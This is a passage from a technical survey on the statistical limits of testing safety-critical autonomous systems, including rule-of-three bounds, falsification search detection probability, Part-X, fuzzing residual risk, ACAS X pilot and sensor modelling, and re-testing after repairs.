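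The bound also covers only one property, chosen before the test. An engineer who searches the results for properties that held will find some that held by luck. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) uses learning theory to calculate how large a random sample must be to check a whole family of specifications at once. The sample size depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of pass and fail it can produce, and not on the system. For k properties, the chance that any of them passes wrongly is at most k times the chance for one, so the number of runs needed rises from 3/P to about (3 + ln k)/P. Checking 1,000 properties to the level of 0.0015 therefore takes about 6,600 clean runs, compared with 2,000 for one property.

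### Very low failure rates

The natural measure for a system that runs continuously is a failure rate λ per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore takes 3/λ hours without failure. Safety targets for the most critical aircraft functions are around one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running side by side. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued on such grounds that testing cannot establish rates this low.

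Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what clean hours predict about the hours to come. If the tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t clean hours the probability density of λ is te^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over this density gives

∫ e^(−λs) te^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s).

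After 10,000 clean hours, the chance of another 10,000 without failure is therefore 50%. The chance of running without failure stays above 95% for only the next 526 hours, or about three weeks. Any stronger prediction needs evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system.

Road deaths are more frequent than the aviation target but still rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles before one could expect to detect the difference with the same confidence. Simulation can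 reduce the miles needed, but only by making failures more common than they are in service, and then the rule of three no longer applies directly.

### Why the rule fails for directed searches

The expression (1 − P)^N holds only if the runs are independent and drawn from the disturbance model. Runs from a falsification tool or an AST search meet neither condition, because these methods select disturbances that look dangerous or resemble earlier ones that did.

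Treating the simulations in an unsuccessful search as independent random runs can make failures seem far rarer than they are. On the car-following problem in ARCH-COMP, ForeSee ran up to 15,000 simulations without finding a failure. If these had been independent random runs, the rule of three would have put the failure probability below 0.0002. But random sampling found a failure after about a dozen simulations on average, so roughly 8% of random inputs fail, about 400 times that bound.

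The opposite error is also possible. On the competition's car speed limit, where CRLFal quickly found failures and random sampling never did, a few hundred clean runs of CRLFal would have been better evidence than thousands of random ones. A tester cannot tell which case applies from the number of runs alone.

One remedy is to reserve some simulations for independent draws from the disturbance model. If 2,000 of 10,000 simulations are drawn this way and none fails, the bound of 0.0015 holds regardless of the results of the other 8,000. The mixture proposals used in importance sampling allow a similar calculation. If every run has a 10% chance of coming from the disturbance model, the chance that it fails is at least 0.1P, so N runs without a failure give P ≤ 30/N. Both bounds are sound, but the directed part of the search does not tighten them.

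### Detection probability

To give that part credit, the tester needs its detection probability, the probability d that the search would find a failure of a given kind if one existed. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the system has a fault of that kind. A search can come back clean in two ways. Either the fault exists and the search missed it, which has probability π(1 − d), or there is no fault, which has probability 1 − π. Bayes' rule then gives

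P(fault | clean search) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

If a search never reports a failure that isn't there, then finding no failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the search finds a fault if there is one. The assumption is reasonable because anyone can replay a counterexample to check that the failure is real.

| Probability of a fault before the search | After a clean search, d = 0.2 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
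|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 47% | 8% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a fault before the search. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 9% when the detection probability is 0.9, but only to 44% when it is 0.2. If a new design probably has faults, even a search that detects nine in ten of them can find nothing and still leave close to even odds that the design has one.

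Repeating a search helps only if the repetitions can fail independently. Two independent unsuccessful searches with d = 0.9 would multiply the odds by 0.01. But ForeSee missed the car-following failure in all ten trials, probably because of something in the method that repetition would not change. Using different methods is better, though several different tools missed the known violation in the steam condenser. A team that treated those results as independent would have wrongly become very confident that there was no violation.

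The risk that remains after an unsuccessful search also depends on how often the missed fault would cause a failure. For example, a search might have a 90% chance of finding a fault that causes one failure in a million runs, but only a 20% chance of finding one that causes a failure in every thousand. If each fault had a 50% chance of being present before the search, the expected failure probability after finding nothing is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from the more frequent fault. With independent random runs, frequent failures are always easier to find than rare ones, because the chance of detecting a failure of probability P in N runs is 1 − (1 − P)^N. With 2,000 runs, this is 86% for a failure that happens once in a thousand runs and 0.2% for one that happens once in a million. A directed search doesn't guarantee that frequent failures are easier to find, so it can miss one that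 would be common in service.

### Planting faults to measure it

The direct way to estimate a detection probability is to put known faults into copies of the system, run the search on each copy with the usual budget, and count how many faults it finds. If it finds 18 of 20, the estimate is 0.9, but with so few faults the true value could be as low as 0.72 at 95% confidence. If the system was as likely as not to have a fault before the search, the chance that it has one after a search that finds nothing is 9% with a detection probability of 0.9 and 22% with 0.72.

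In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated F-16 with a system that should keep it from hitting the ground. The search could vary the initial roll, pitch and yaw, and a run failed if the altitude reached zero within 15 seconds. Starting the aircraft higher leaves fewer combinations of angles that lead to a crash, so changing the starting altitude is much like planting faults of different sizes. They ran their own search method, also called Part-X, and uniform random sampling 50 times at each altitude.

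| Starting altitude (feet) | Share of inputs that fail, from random sampling | Part-X: repetitions that found a failure | Random sampling: repetitions that found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 | 50 |
| 2,338.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 35 | 15 |
| 2,338.2 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 23 | 6 |
| 2,338.4 | none found | 4 | 0 |

Part-X used at most 5,000 simulations per repetition. Random sampling seems to have used 250,000, because the reported shares would otherwise be impossible. With a budget of 5,000 simulations, random sampling would have about a 1% chance of finding a failure at 2,338.0 feet, compared with about 70% for Part-X.

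A tester who had measured Part-X only at 2,300 feet would have put its detection probability near 100%. At 2,338.4 feet, with the same aircraft, property and settings, it was 8%. If the tester had put the chance of a fault at 50% before searching at 2,338.4 feet, finding nothing would have lowered it only to 48%.

Planted faults are likely to make a search look more effective than it is. Engineers plant the faults they can think of, and they have usually looked for those already. The faults that remain in a mature system are those that earlier reviews and tests missed, so they are probably harder for the search to find as well. Real faults from the system's own history are more natural, but they are on record only because somebody found them. A planted fault also has to give the same kind of warning as the real one. If robustness falls steadily as the disturbances approach the planted fault,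 finding it is weak evidence that the search would find a fault that appears without warning when a controller changes mode.

Delecki and colleagues measured coverage without having to invent faults, by comparing a search with a large set of failures from direct Monte Carlo. But this took two billion simulations for the lunar lander, and a tester who could run that many would have little need for the search.

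### Bounds from smoothness

Several methods try to use a finite set of runs without failures to guarantee something about the disturbances between the ones tested. They all have to assume something about how the system behaves under those untested disturbances.

The simplest assumption is that robustness cannot change too quickly. If it changes by at most L (a Lipschitz constant) per unit change in the disturbances, a safe run with robustness r rules out any failure within a distance of r/L. In the toy problem, L is 1 and the robustness at x = 0 is 3. One run at zero therefore proves the system is safe for every gust between −3 and 3, which justifies the earlier upper bound of 0.0027 on P. Reaching the same bound with the rule of three would take about 1,100 random runs without a failure.

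This does not carry over to long simulations, because each added disturbance multiplies the number of runs needed to cover the space. With ten grid points per disturbance, one disturbance takes 10 runs and three take 1,000. An encounter with two disturbances at each of 50 steps has 100 disturbances and needs 10¹⁰⁰ runs. Even that grid leaves large gaps. If each disturbance ranges from 0 to 1 and the grid points are 0.1 apart, the center of a cell is 0.05 from the nearest grid point in each coordinate. Over 100 coordinates, the straight-line distance is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, which is half the range of a single disturbance.

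The tester also has to know L. Comparing tested points gives only a lower bound on L, because the robustness may change faster elsewhere. Many of the systems discussed here have no finite L, because the robustness can jump when a controller changes mode.

### Gaussian-process bounds

A Gaussian process, the model that Bayesian optimization fits to robustness values, replaces the strict limit on slope with the assumption that values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. In *Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang and Arcaini (2021) fit such a model to the simulations from a falsification run that found no failure. They then look for the inputs where the model predicts the lowest robustness, and use the probability that robustness is positive at all of them as their measure of confidence that no failure exists.

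This approach handles adaptive searches better than the rule of three does because, once the model is fixed, its prediction at an untested point depends on the results at the tested points, not on why the search chose them.

Part-X goes further and estimates what share of the input space fails. It works by dividing up the space:

1. Start with the whole input space as one region. Simulate a spread of points in it and fit a Gaussian process to the robustness values.
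2. Simulate a few more points, chosen because the model predicts that they may have low robustness.
3. If the model's lower limit on robustness is above zero throughout the region, classify the region as safe. If the upper limit is below zero throughout, classify it as failing.
4. Otherwise, cut the region in two and treat each half in the same way, with its own Gaussian process.
5. Keep testing the classified regions too, most of all where the model gives failure the highest probability, and reopen a region if the new results contradict its label.
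6. Stop when the budget runs out or the undecided regions are too small to cut.

Part-X uses separate models, so it can handle jumps in robustness as long as the function is smooth within each piece. Like Bayesian safety validation, it can still miss a small failure region.

In the F-16 experiment, the lowest altitude that Part-X found rose by about a foot for each extra foot of starting altitude, which suggests that the last failures disappear at a starting altitude just below 2,338.5 feet. There, Part-X found no failure and estimated that 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ of the inputs fail, which is probably too high, the safer mistake. But at 2,338.0 feet, where failures do exist, the estimate was 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the 95% interval included zero at both altitudes, so an engineer could not have used these numbers to tell the failing system from the one that is probably safe. At 2,350 feet, with a margin of more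 than 11 feet, the estimate fell to 4 × 10⁻⁹. The intervals came from the variation among 50 repetitions, so a tester who runs Part-X once does not get them.

Pedrielli and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the wrongly classified volume stays within a tolerance. Each classified region contributes a factor of 1 − δ to this limit, where

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n.

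Here n is the number of tested points in the region, α is a significance level, and p is a probability calculated from the model. With 40 points and α at 5%, δ is at least 0.28. Ten such regions bring the guaranteed probability down to 3.5% or less, which is too low to be useful. Such bounds also normally assume that points are drawn independently, but Part-X chooses some of its points to look for failures. The F-16 results are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

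The proof also assumes that the tester knows the parameters of the Gaussian process. The most important is θ, which sets how quickly the correlation between two inputs, e^(−θ(x − x′)²), fades with distance. If θ is 1, the model's uncertainty halfway between two tested points one unit apart is about a third of the overall spread of robustness values. If θ is 100, the two tests provide almost no information about that midpoint. In practice the program estimates θ from the simulations, and if all of those lie in smooth areas, the model will treat the rest of the space as smooth too.

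The journal version of *Part-X*, by Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, advises practitioners to keep adding tests until they reach the confidence they want. But for given parameters, the model's uncertainty shrinks with every added test, whatever the result, so a model with the wrong θ will also reach that confidence.

The share of the input space that causes failures is a failure probability only if all inputs are equally likely. In the toy problem, gusts between −5 and −3.2 make up 18% of the range from −5 to 5 but occur only about 0.07% of the time.

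### Coverage measures

Testers who have no disturbance model, or who are looking for failures of extremely low probability, can instead measure how well their runs fill the space. Corso and colleagues describe two such measures. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Because it is hard to calculate in many dimensions and depends entirely on the worst gap, a common substitute averages over a grid:

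C = 1 − (1/δ) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/n,

where n is the number of grid points, δ is their spacing, and dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. For the toy problem, one could use the ten grid points −4.5, −3.5 and so on up to 4.5. Tests at the middle four give a coverage of 40%. Tests at all ten give 100%, and two of them find the region below −3.2, but none lands in the narrow strip at 3. A finer grid would reveal the gap. In 100 dimensions, no grid fine enough to be useful is small enough to calculate.

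Star discrepancy compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the volume, and takes the largest difference. If that difference is 0.2%, any gap, meaning a box with no tests in it, makes up at most 0.2% of the space. To conclude that the system is safe, the tester must also assume that every failure region is larger than the largest gap, and black-box testing provides no evidence for that. The strip in the toy problem makes up 0.1% of the range from −5 to 5, so it could fit in such a gap.

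For long runs, measuring coverage of the states that the simulation reaches, such as positions and speeds, can be more practical than measuring coverage of the disturbances. Many states may be impossible to reach, so even unlimited testing may not achieve full coverage. Corso and colleagues describe a stopping rule that allows for this by ending the search when the increase in coverage per added test becomes small. But the increase also becomes small when a search is stuck. ForeSee's runs on the car-following problem might have looked complete by this rule if they kept returning to the same kind of traffic.

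### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers face the same question on a much larger scale. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, often thousands per second, and looks for crashes. When a fuzzing campaign has found no bug, the residual risk is the probability that the next input would reveal one. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out how to bound it by watching which parts of the code each input reaches:

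residual risk ≤ probability that the next input reaches something new ≤ expected number of new things it reaches.

Böhme's framework *STADS*, short for "software testing as species discovery", borrows an idea from ecology. A naturalist who has seen many species only once probably has many more to find, while one who has seen every species on the list repeatedly has probably found almost all of them. The Good–Turing estimator quantifies this by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. In software testing, the species are pieces of code. Unlike the rule of three, the estimator can use more information from failure-free runs than how many there were.

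Unlike a wildlife observation, one program input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once. In Lee and Böhme's example, the 100th input enters a rarely used branch and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate jumps to 10.2, which cannot be a probability. Their estimator instead counts the inputs that reached at least one piece seen only once, and gives 3 in 100. In tests on eight real programs with independently generated inputs, its median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. They also measured the risk of actual crashes in four programs, where Good–Turing's error was between about 120 and 3,600 times the true risk and their estimator's was between about 40 and 350 times. Both estimates were too high, so a tester who relied on them would err on the side of safety and test for longer than necessary.

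Most modern fuzzers are adaptive. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations of it, so the probability of finding a particular bug rises as the campaign goes on. Estimators that assume independent inputs therefore understate the risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the understatement is substantial, and that reaching the reported risk level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing. One was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The other two, including an adapted version of their own estimator, were too high by factors of about 70 and 30.

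According to *STADS* (2018), the bias from searching hardest where something has already been found shrinks as discoveries slow down. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing corrections from ecologists, whose searches have the same bias. It adds that software testers have an advantage because they can measure the bias during the campaign, by comparing an estimator's predictions with what the fuzzer then finds. A team searching for vehicle failures could do the same with new kinds of near miss. If the team estimates from the first half of the search that the second half will reveal five new kinds, and it reveals 40, the team should not trust its estimate of what is still missing.

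Applying the rest of the method to vehicles and aircraft is harder. A fuzzer can list the code that an input reached, but someone has to decide what counts as a new kind of traffic situation, and the estimate depends on that decision. The bound also assumes that a bug appears when an input reaches something new. A fault in familiar code that appears only at one unusual speed would break that assumption. Residual risk also refers to the next input that the fuzzer generates. To estimate the risk for the next flight or mile, the inputs would have to follow the disturbance model, and a team that can do enough of those runs can use the rule of three.

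## Failures outside the simulator and the disturbance model

Even a sound bound on the failure probability applies only to the simulated system under the assumed disturbances. The real failure probability can be higher if the tester left out an event that happens in service, gave an event the wrong probability, or used a simulator that simulates it incorrectly. These errors affect the three search tasks differently.

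| Error | Falsification | Most likely failure | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Misses every failure that needs the event | May miss a likelier failure | Leaves out the event's contribution |
| Wrong probability | Counterexamples remain valid | May rank failures in the wrong order | Can be far too high or too low |
| Wrong simulation of an event | Reports failures that cannot happen and misses some that can | May return a failure that cannot happen | Can be far too high or too low |

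Suppose a system fails once in a million simulated runs. In service, a sensor freezes in one run in 10,000, and the system then fails 10% of the time. If the simulator leaves out frozen sensors, it misses an additional failure probability of 10⁻⁵, so the true probability is about 11 times the simulated one. More simulations would not reveal this. Leaving out a rare event can also make the estimate too high, but only slightly. If the system never failed with a frozen sensor, the true probability would be lower than the simulated one by one part in 10,000.

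### A crash that continued after the collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. In its 2023 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull out of traffic.

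A search for collisions could easily miss this sequence. AST runs normally stop at the first failure, before the car would decide whether to pull over. In the crosswalk tests described earlier, pedestrians could walk in unusual ways, but no other car could throw one into the road. A filter that keeps only avoidable collisions might also discard the run, because the car may have been unable to avoid the first contact, even though the fault that engineers could correct came afterwards.

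To look for such failures, the tester would have to continue the simulation after contact and add a property such as "after hitting a person, the car stays where it is". The simulator would also need a realistic model of what the sensors detect when someone is under the car.

### How a small error in the tail grows

A system that fails only when a gust is more than five standard deviations below average has a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ if gusts follow a normal distribution. If one gust in 100 instead comes from stormier weather, with twice the usual standard deviation, the threshold for those gusts is only 2.5 standard deviations away, and they cross it 0.62% of the time. They contribute 0.01 × 0.0062 = 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, which becomes about 218 times as high.

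The storms raise the overall standard deviation by only 1.5%. An estimate from 1,000 recorded gusts would have a standard error of about 2.2%, so comparing standard deviations would probably not reveal the problem.

Falsification could find the same counterexamples under either model, and a perfect AST search would return a gust at the threshold in both cases. Importance sampling with the original model would give an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, perhaps with a very small standard error. The tester can check how much the estimate depends on the disturbance model without running new simulations. Changing the model changes the weights but not the outcomes of the runs, so the tester can recalculate the estimate from stored runs under several plausible models, provided that the proposal distribution covers the failures that matter under each.

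AST is more vulnerable to errors in the disturbance model when it compares failures caused by different kinds of disturbance. Suppose a gust three standard deviations from the mean causes one failure, and a pilot delay 3.2 standard deviations above the mean causes another. If both disturbances follow normal distributions, the gust failure has 1.86 times the probability density of the delay failure. But if the standard deviation of pilot delays is 10% larger than the model assumes, the delay failure becomes more likely, by a factor of about 1.2.

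### How often pilots follow advisories

The ACAS X stress tests assumed that every pilot obeys after a fixed delay. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) reviews evidence that many do not. In radar data from around 20 large US airports, excluding parallel approaches, pilots responded to 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend. In a European sample of 1,176 advisories of all kinds, pilots had ignored or done the opposite of 10% of initial advisories after eight seconds. The figure was 27% for advisories to climb or descend. A survey of 3,800 pilots suggests that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories.

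If two pilots decide independently and each has a 10% chance of not responding, neither responds in 1% of encounters. If the chance is 38%, neither responds in 14%. But it is doubtful that they decide independently. The most common reason in the survey for not following an advisory was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. On a clear day both pilots may be able to see each other's aircraft, which makes it more likely that both ignore their advisories but may also make ignoring them less dangerous.

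Conventional validation studies simulate each encounter once with standard pilots, then again with one pilot who never responds. For a response probability R, they combine the results as

P = R × P(NMAC if both respond) + (1 − R) × P(NMAC if one does not).

This leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. It also assumes that a pilot who responds does so with exactly the standard delay and acceleration.

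### Simulating pilots and sensors together

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), used an agent-based model, which represents each pilot, instrument and aircraft separately and simulates how they affect one another. The main comparison used four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would end in an NMAC if nobody intervened. In one set the aircraft flew straight, in another at least one turned, in a third at least one changed its vertical speed, and the last combined turns with changes in vertical speed. For both TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa, the variant of ACAS X for large airliners, Stroeve simulated each encounter 20 times with different random errors, giving a million runs per set for each system.

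Each altimeter had a constant error, drawn at the start of the run with a standard deviation of about 54 feet, plus a smaller error that changed gradually. The measured distance and direction of the other aircraft also had errors. In some tests the pilots' accelerations varied, and their delays varied around the standard values of 5 seconds for a first advisory and 2.5 seconds for later ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds.

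Conventional studies account for altimeter errors after the simulation. They take the vertical distance from an error-free run and calculate the chance that a random error would bring it below 100 feet. The table shows how much higher the NMAC probability was when Stroeve included the same altimeter errors during the simulation, with pilots who always gave the standard response.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
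|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The 63% figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 50 NMACs. Even if these were independent, the simulated probability would have a relative standard error of 14%. The study calculates its confidence intervals as if all million runs were independent, but each encounter appears 20 times, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

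The conventional correction fails because an altimeter error can change the advisory as well as the measured distance. Stroeve gives an example in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, with two descending aircraft and only one pilot who responds. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first advises that pilot to keep descending, then to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. With one set of sensor errors, it advises the pilot to descend faster instead, and an NMAC follows. The combined error of the two altimeters has a standard deviation of 76 feet. Under the conventional correction, only an error of nearly 17 standard deviations would turn 1,376 feet into an NMAC, so the calculated probability of an NMAC in this encounter would be practically zero.

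Sensor errors do not always add risk. For ACAS Xa in encounters with turns, adding errors in distance and direction to the altimeter errors reduced the number of NMACs, because the extra errors improved more advisories than they worsened.

### What variable pilots changed

Pilot behavior had a larger effect than sensor errors or the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. With sensor errors and standard pilots, the NMAC probability was at most 0.39% in all four sets. When each pilot had a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory, it was between 1.03% and 2.11%. One percentage point of this follows from the assumptions, because neither pilot responds in 1% of encounters and every such encounter in these sets ends in an NMAC. The conventional formula omits that contribution. For TCAS in straight flight, one unresponsive pilot led to an NMAC in about one encounter in 210, so the formula with R = 0.9 gives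 about 0.05%, less than a twentieth of the simulated value.

When pilots could change their minds at later advisories, the probability was between 0.12% and 0.95%. An analyst therefore needs to know how often pilots ignore an advisory and whether the same pilots ignore the next one.

Even when every pilot responded, variable timing raised the NMAC probability in the three sets with turns or changes in vertical speed, by 13% to 30% for TCAS and by 34% to 600% for ACAS Xa. In the set that combined both kinds of maneuver, ACAS Xa had about 13% fewer NMACs than TCAS when both were tested with standard pilots, but more than TCAS when timing varied.

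*Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar reversal in a single encounter between two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude. Without random errors, TCAS produced a vertical distance of 900 feet and ACAS Xa 1,200 feet. Neither had an NMAC in 10,000 runs with sensor errors, or in 10,000 more that also varied the pilots' delays and maneuvers. When pilots had an 80% chance of responding to each advisory, NMACs occurred in 0.58% of runs with TCAS and 1.14% with ACAS Xa. The average distance was still larger with ACAS Xa, so comparing averages would have favored the system with more NMACs.

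A slow response can also be worse than none. In another encounter that Stroeve describes, two aircraft with ACAS Xa pass 659 feet apart vertically if both pilots respond normally, and 450 feet apart if one does nothing. If that pilot responds late, the system reverses its advisory just as the pilot begins to follow the first one, and the aircraft have an NMAC. A tester who modeled poor pilot performance only as a lack of response would miss this failure.

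The choice of encounters can also hide failures. Stroeve's 2023 study also simulated encounters that would have narrowly avoided an NMAC without any advisory, and in some of them the advisories caused one. For ACAS Xa, the rate of NMACs caused this way was 7.6% to 21.3% of the rate of NMACs that remained in the original sets, depending on the maneuvers. If such encounters are ten times as common in service as encounters heading for an NMAC, NMACs caused by advisories could account for a large share of the risk.

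Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa may be more sensitive to these errors because its developers tuned it using the conventional correction. They could have improved the system's score partly by fitting it to that method's assumptions. A later test based on the same assumptions would probably miss the resulting weakness, so Stroeve recommends independent models for certification.

The NMAC probabilities in these studies are not rates for any real airspace. Stroeve drew the encounters from uniform distributions and placed them all near 12,000 feet, whereas in real traffic straight flight is much more common than simultaneous turns and climbs. The sensor models also cover only normal operation, so they leave out an altimeter that stops working or gives readings far outside its usual range.

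### Does a sensor specification bound the danger?

In the trucking study, Warner and colleagues set the disturbance model at the limit of a sensor specification instead of measuring a real sensor's errors. They argued that any sensor meeting the specification would have errors no larger than those in the model, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. A practical advantage is that the results apply to a requirement rather than to one particular sensor. But a limit on the size of the errors is not enough to support the argument.

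It assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous. The ACAS Xa results above are a counterexample, since removing some of the errors increased the number of NMACs. A truck's planner might reject a position that suddenly jumps by several meters but accept one that is wrong by half a meter. A limit on the standard deviation also does not limit rare, large errors, because a sensor can have a smaller standard deviation than the model and still produce extreme errors more often.

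The model also assumes that errors average zero and are independent from one time step to the next. Its standard deviation for sideways errors is 0.2 plus 0.00625 times the sideways distance. If these figures are in meters, a vehicle 3.5 meters to the side has a standard deviation of about 0.22 meters. Suppose a collision requires the average error over 50 time steps to be at least 0.2 meters to the left. The probability depends on how the errors are related:

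| Sideways errors, each typically 0.22 m | Chance that 50 errors average at least 0.2 m to the left |
|---|---|
| Independent, as in the trucking model | About 1 in 10 billion |
| Correlated, with 88% of each error carrying over to the next | About 4% |
| Constant error of 0.2 m to the left, plus small random errors averaging zero | About 50% |

Independent errors mostly cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.22/√50, or about 0.03 meters, but correlated errors cancel much less. The 88% comes from the NLR model of gradual altimeter error and may not be right for a truck's sensors, but it shows how much the assumption matters. All three sensors have the same typical error at any moment and could meet the same limit on that error.

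This example is relevant because Warner and colleagues found that a leftward bias in the errors was necessary to cause a cut-in collision. Their 2,000 random runs without a crash simulated a sensor with independent errors, so they provide very little evidence about a sensor whose errors persist.

AST and DiFS can find sequences with persistent errors because they choose the errors, but the likelihood score does not measure how unusual such a sequence is. In the example above, 50 errors of exactly 0.2 meters to the left have about 100 times the density of a typical random sequence because each error is slightly smaller than usual. The sequence is extremely unusual only because its errors all point the same way. This may help explain why the DiFS collisions scored about as likely as ordinary runs, although 2,000 ordinary runs contained no collision.

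A specification could support the argument better if it limited constant and time-correlated errors separately. Aviation standards do some of this. They allow a constant error of 125 feet and a varying error of 50 feet in the measured distance to another aircraft. The trucking model would still leave out cases where the sensors miss a vehicle or report one car as two. Warner and colleagues also say they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.

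### Checking simulated failures on real systems

A tester can look for simulator errors by repeating some runs on hardware. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track. About 60% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of the safe cases stayed safe. Repeating the safe cases was important because repeating only simulated failures can reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulator missed.

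Track tests are expensive, so it helps to choose them well. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use many tests of a cheap substitute, the proxy, to choose a few tests of the system that matters, the target. They first fit a statistical model to the target tests done so far. For each new scenario, they estimate the risk from similar scenarios:

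estimated risk = average predicted target risk − β × (average proxy score in the same scenarios − average proxy score in additional scenarios).

The factor β is larger when proxy scores and predicted target risks rise and fall together. If β is 0.5 and the proxy scores in the first group are 0.1 higher than in the additional scenarios, the method lowers its risk estimate by 0.05. This adjustment reduces the effect of an unrepresentative sample, but Parashar and colleagues note that it does not remove bias in the fitted model.

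In each round, the method selects scenarios unlike those already tested and keeps the ones with a high estimated risk. It groups these by similarity, tests one from each group on the target, and refits the model. Parashar and colleagues tried it on four problems, and the target appears to have been a physical machine in only one of them.

| Problem | Cheap proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path | Replay of recorded traffic | Simulation in which the planner controls the car |
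| Grasping with a robot arm | Photorealistic simulator | Another simulator with different visual settings |
| Detecting vehicles | Synthetic copies of road images | Recorded images from real roads |
| Following speed commands | Simulated four-legged robot | Unitree Go2 robot, apparently a physical one |

The new method reportedly found up to twice as many failures as the baselines, but many of the margins are smaller. In path planning, about 32% of the tests it chose exposed a failure at one severity level, compared with 27% for BAMS, a rival method, and just over 20% for random sampling. With the four-legged robot, 60% of the new method's tests exposed a failure at the lowest severity threshold, compared with 50% for BAMS. The two methods were equal at the next threshold. At the highest, the new method found failures in 20% of tests and BAMS found none. Each method had only 30 robot tests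 and two repetitions, so a difference of 10 percentage points is about three tests.

The proxy helped most when its results resembled the target's. For vehicle detection, the correlation between proxy scores and predicted target risk was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24% for the same number of samples. In path planning, the correlation in the failure regions was only about 0.15, so β was close to zero and the proxy added little. In the grasping problem, the method found cases where the robot arm succeeded in the proxy simulator but failed in the target simulator, which a search using only the proxy would have classified as safe.

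The target tests can correct errors in how the simulator plays out a known scenario, but they do not measure how often that scenario occurs in service. The method also selects tests from a fixed set of scenarios, so it cannot select a test of an event that nobody included.

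## Repairing found failures and using searches in a safety argument

Developers who find a failure normally repair it and run the search again. If the second run finds nothing, the system has probably improved, but the result is weaker evidence of safety than a first run that found nothing would have been. The repair removed a failure that this search finds easily, so any remaining failures are more likely to be ones it tends to miss.

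### Before and after a repair

Suppose a system may have two faults, each with a 50% chance of being present, and each would cause a failure once in 100,000 runs. If the easy fault is present, the search has a 90% chance of finding it. For the hard fault, the chance is only 5%. The rule for detection probability from the section on unsuccessful searches gives these results:

| Stage | Chance of the easy fault | Chance of the hard fault | Expected failures per million runs |
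|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 50% | 50% | 10.0 |
| After a clean first search | 9% | 49% | 5.8 |
| After the search finds only the easy fault and developers repair it | 0% | 49% | 4.9 |
| After a clean rerun on the repaired system | 0% | 47% | 4.7 |

A first search that finds no failures lowers the expected failure probability by 42%, while a rerun that finds none lowers it by less than 3%. The team learned little from the rerun because it had a 98% chance of finding no failures, compared with 54% for the first search.

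The rerun is still a good test of the repair itself. If there was a 20% chance that the repair had not worked, a rerun that finds no failure cuts that chance to about 2%.

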